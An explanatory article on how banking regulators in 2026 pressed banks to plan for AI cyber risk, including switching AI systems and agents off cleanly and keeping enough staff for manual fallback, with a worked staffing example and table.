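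Even the best staff can't solve all of the problem, because a bank can install a supplier's patch but usually can't write one. In December, Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies and to find "quick and dirty" answers.

### Other authorities' approaches

The Bank of England chose a less formal approach. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called the ECB's warning sensible but said "it's not about issuing edicts", according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. He preferred to bring banks together to share what they know about weaknesses. On the same day, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve argued for a lighter touch on lower-risk uses of AI. Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks* that the largest American banks still had to respond to the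 ECB because its letter covered the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley.

By October British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to look at "bare metal" recovery, according to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times. This relies on a backup system that is entirely independent of the bank's main technology and can take over if attackers compromise it. Such systems are expensive, and the authorities planned to work with banks instead of imposing a requirement.

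American agencies asked how banks would shut down AI agents, whether banks can trace and audit the agents' decisions, whether agents help to defend banks' systems, and whether banks use Chinese-developed AI. The agencies were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

### What followed the October deadline

Banks sent their plans to the ECB teams that supervise them. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro-area finance ministers, said on 9 November that the ECB was assessing the plans and would share good practices with the industry. In her letter, Buch promised the conclusions only to the banks, so the public may never learn how many plans deal with working without AI.

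Ten days later the ECB published the results of its yearly review of banks. It found weaknesses in cyber security, IT controls or supplier management at 92% of them, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026). *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores. The plans had arrived less than three weeks before these results, so the review can hardly have judged them, but it shows how much they had to put right.

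The ECB also imposed about half as many new corrective measures as the year before, on 78 banks, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026). The ECB had simplified its review to focus on the most severe risks, so the drop isn't good evidence of improvement. It intends to carry out on-site inspections and simulated attacks between 2027 and 2029. These should reveal more than the banks' plans can, because a plan may describe a recovery team that the bank has since cut.

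### How to switch an AI system off

One of Reuters' unnamed sources said that euro-zone banks also had to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and that some firms still had significant gaps. In her letter, Buch asks banks to list their IT assets but doesn't ask them to map AI or be able to switch it off, so this request may have come up in talks with individual banks.

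A bank needs the map because its AI systems are usually connected to other programs. A credit score may feed the program that sets interest rates and another that decides how much money to hold against losses. If staff turn off the scoring model without knowing this, the other programs may stop or keep using old scores. A product the bank bought for another purpose may also contain AI that staff don't know about.

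Agents are harder to stop cleanly than models that only produce a score. Suppose an agent handles refunds in five steps, and the bank switches it off while 400 refunds are in progress. It has approved some refunds without sending the money, and sent others without recording the payment. An employee who takes over without a reliable record may pay some customers twice and others not at all. The American question about tracing agents' decisions is therefore relevant to how a bank recovers, as well as to who is to blame.

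The bank needs something to do the work in the meantime. An independent backup helps if attackers have destroyed the main system, but much less if the bank no longer trusts the AI itself, because the backup may hold a copy of the same faulty model. The alternatives are people, simple rules or an older model, if the bank has kept one.

People also need data to work by hand, and even an experienced clerk can't do much without seeing account balances. Sukand Ramachandran of the consultancy BCG told Reuters that banks need clean copies of critical data, held separately. Without them, he said, a serious attack could lock customers out of their accounts and disrupt payments across the economy.

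### Three days by hand with 70% fewer staff

Suppose a bank has to check 6,000 held payments a day. It used to employ 100 people to do this, who each checked 60. Then it introduced an AI system that settles 70% of the payments, and it cut the team to 30 people, who check the other 1,800. One morning the bank finds that the AI has been releasing payments it should have stopped, and switches it off for three working days.

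The team now has to handle all 6,000 cases. If *n* people each check *c* cases a day,

cases waiting after three days = 3 × (6,000 − *n* × *c*).

At their old speed, 30 people would check 1,800 cases a day and leave 12,600 waiting after three days. They probably won't reach that speed, because they are out of practice with whole cases and some joined after the AI arrived. At 40 cases each, they would check 1,200 a day, a fifth of the total, and leave 14,400 waiting after three days. To keep up at that speed, the bank would need 150 people, 50% more than it had before the AI.

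The trouble continues after the AI is working again. It can settle its 70% of the waiting cases overnight, but the other 30% go to a team that already has a full day's work. If all 30 people work two hours beyond their eight-hour day, they can clear 450 waiting cases a day.

| Team during the outage | Cases checked a day | Cases waiting after three days | Working days to catch up, with overtime |
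|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, in practice | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 people, out of practice | 1,600 | 13,200 | 3.3 |
| 30 people, in practice | 1,800 | 12,600 | 8.4 |
| 30 people, out of practice | 1,200 | 14,400 | 9.6 |

Keeping 40 people instead of 30 hardly reduces the number of cases waiting after three days, but it cuts the time to catch up from nearly two working weeks to less than one. It also gives the bank some spare capacity every day, which it wouldn't have with 30. On ordinary days the extra ten could check samples of the AI's decisions, which would keep them in practice and might have revealed the fault earlier.

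The bank can also decide which payments to check first. If 1,200 of the 6,000 are urgent, such as wages and house purchases, the out-of-practice team of 30 can just about check those and leave the rest. The outage would then be unpleasant but not disastrous. However, somebody has to be able to pick out the urgent payments without the AI, and the bank has to have decided beforehand who may tell the other customers to wait.

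The example assumes that the whole team comes to work, that it makes no more mistakes than usual, and that the number of payments has not grown since the job cuts. If cheap automatic checking had encouraged the bank to take on 20% more business, the same 30 people would face 7,200 cases a day and check only a sixth of them.

### When a manual fallback makes little sense

Some services never had a realistic manual fallback. If a bank's customers make two million card payments a day and a person needs one minute to check each for fraud, the bank would need about 4,760 people working seven hours each, and customers would still have to wait at the till. A sensible fallback is a set of simple rules, such as a lower spending limit, though these would refuse some honest customers and miss some fraud. The bank needs only a few people who know enough about fraud to choose those limits quickly.

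For some failures, the fallback may be outside the bank. In November, the ECB proposed telling customers to hold "sufficient cash" in case an attack affects their bank.

Manual work also has risks. In its yearly review, the ECB criticised banks for relying too much on manual processes to compile data about their risks. These processes are slow, and a bank needs the data quickly in a crisis. Keeping them only so that staff stay in practice would leave the bank with this weakness. It could instead automate the work and have staff rebuild one report by hand every few months.

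A thinly staffed bank may also recover better with AI than without it. AI can search a large system for traces of an attacker, compare restored records with older copies and sort a backlog by urgency. According to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026), the European Banking Authority reported that banks already use the most advanced models to find weaknesses in their systems. British supervisors have asked banks to do this, and one of Reuters' sources thought they were doing a good job so far. A bank that refused AI would respond more slowly to faster attackers, which is why Buch's letter encourages the use of AI in defence.

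These are good arguments for using AI, but they don't remove the need for people. Buch and the European Banking Authority both say the benefits depend on human oversight. A bank that relies on one supplier for both a system and the tool to recover it may lose both if that supplier fails. Banks may also lack access to the AI tools they need. In July euro-zone banks could not use Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic with cyber abilities so strong that access to it was restricted.

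Banks have the strongest reason to keep a manual fallback for services where a delay of hours does serious harm, simple rules would make too many mistakes, and there are few enough urgent cases for people to handle. These include the held payments, large business loans and decisions to freeze a customer's account. For each service, a bank could have staff work without the AI for one quiet day a year, recording the AI's answers but hiding them from staff, and count how many cases staff finish and how many they get right. This would delay work by a day, but the bank would learn more from it than from a written plan about whether it still has enough people who know the work.
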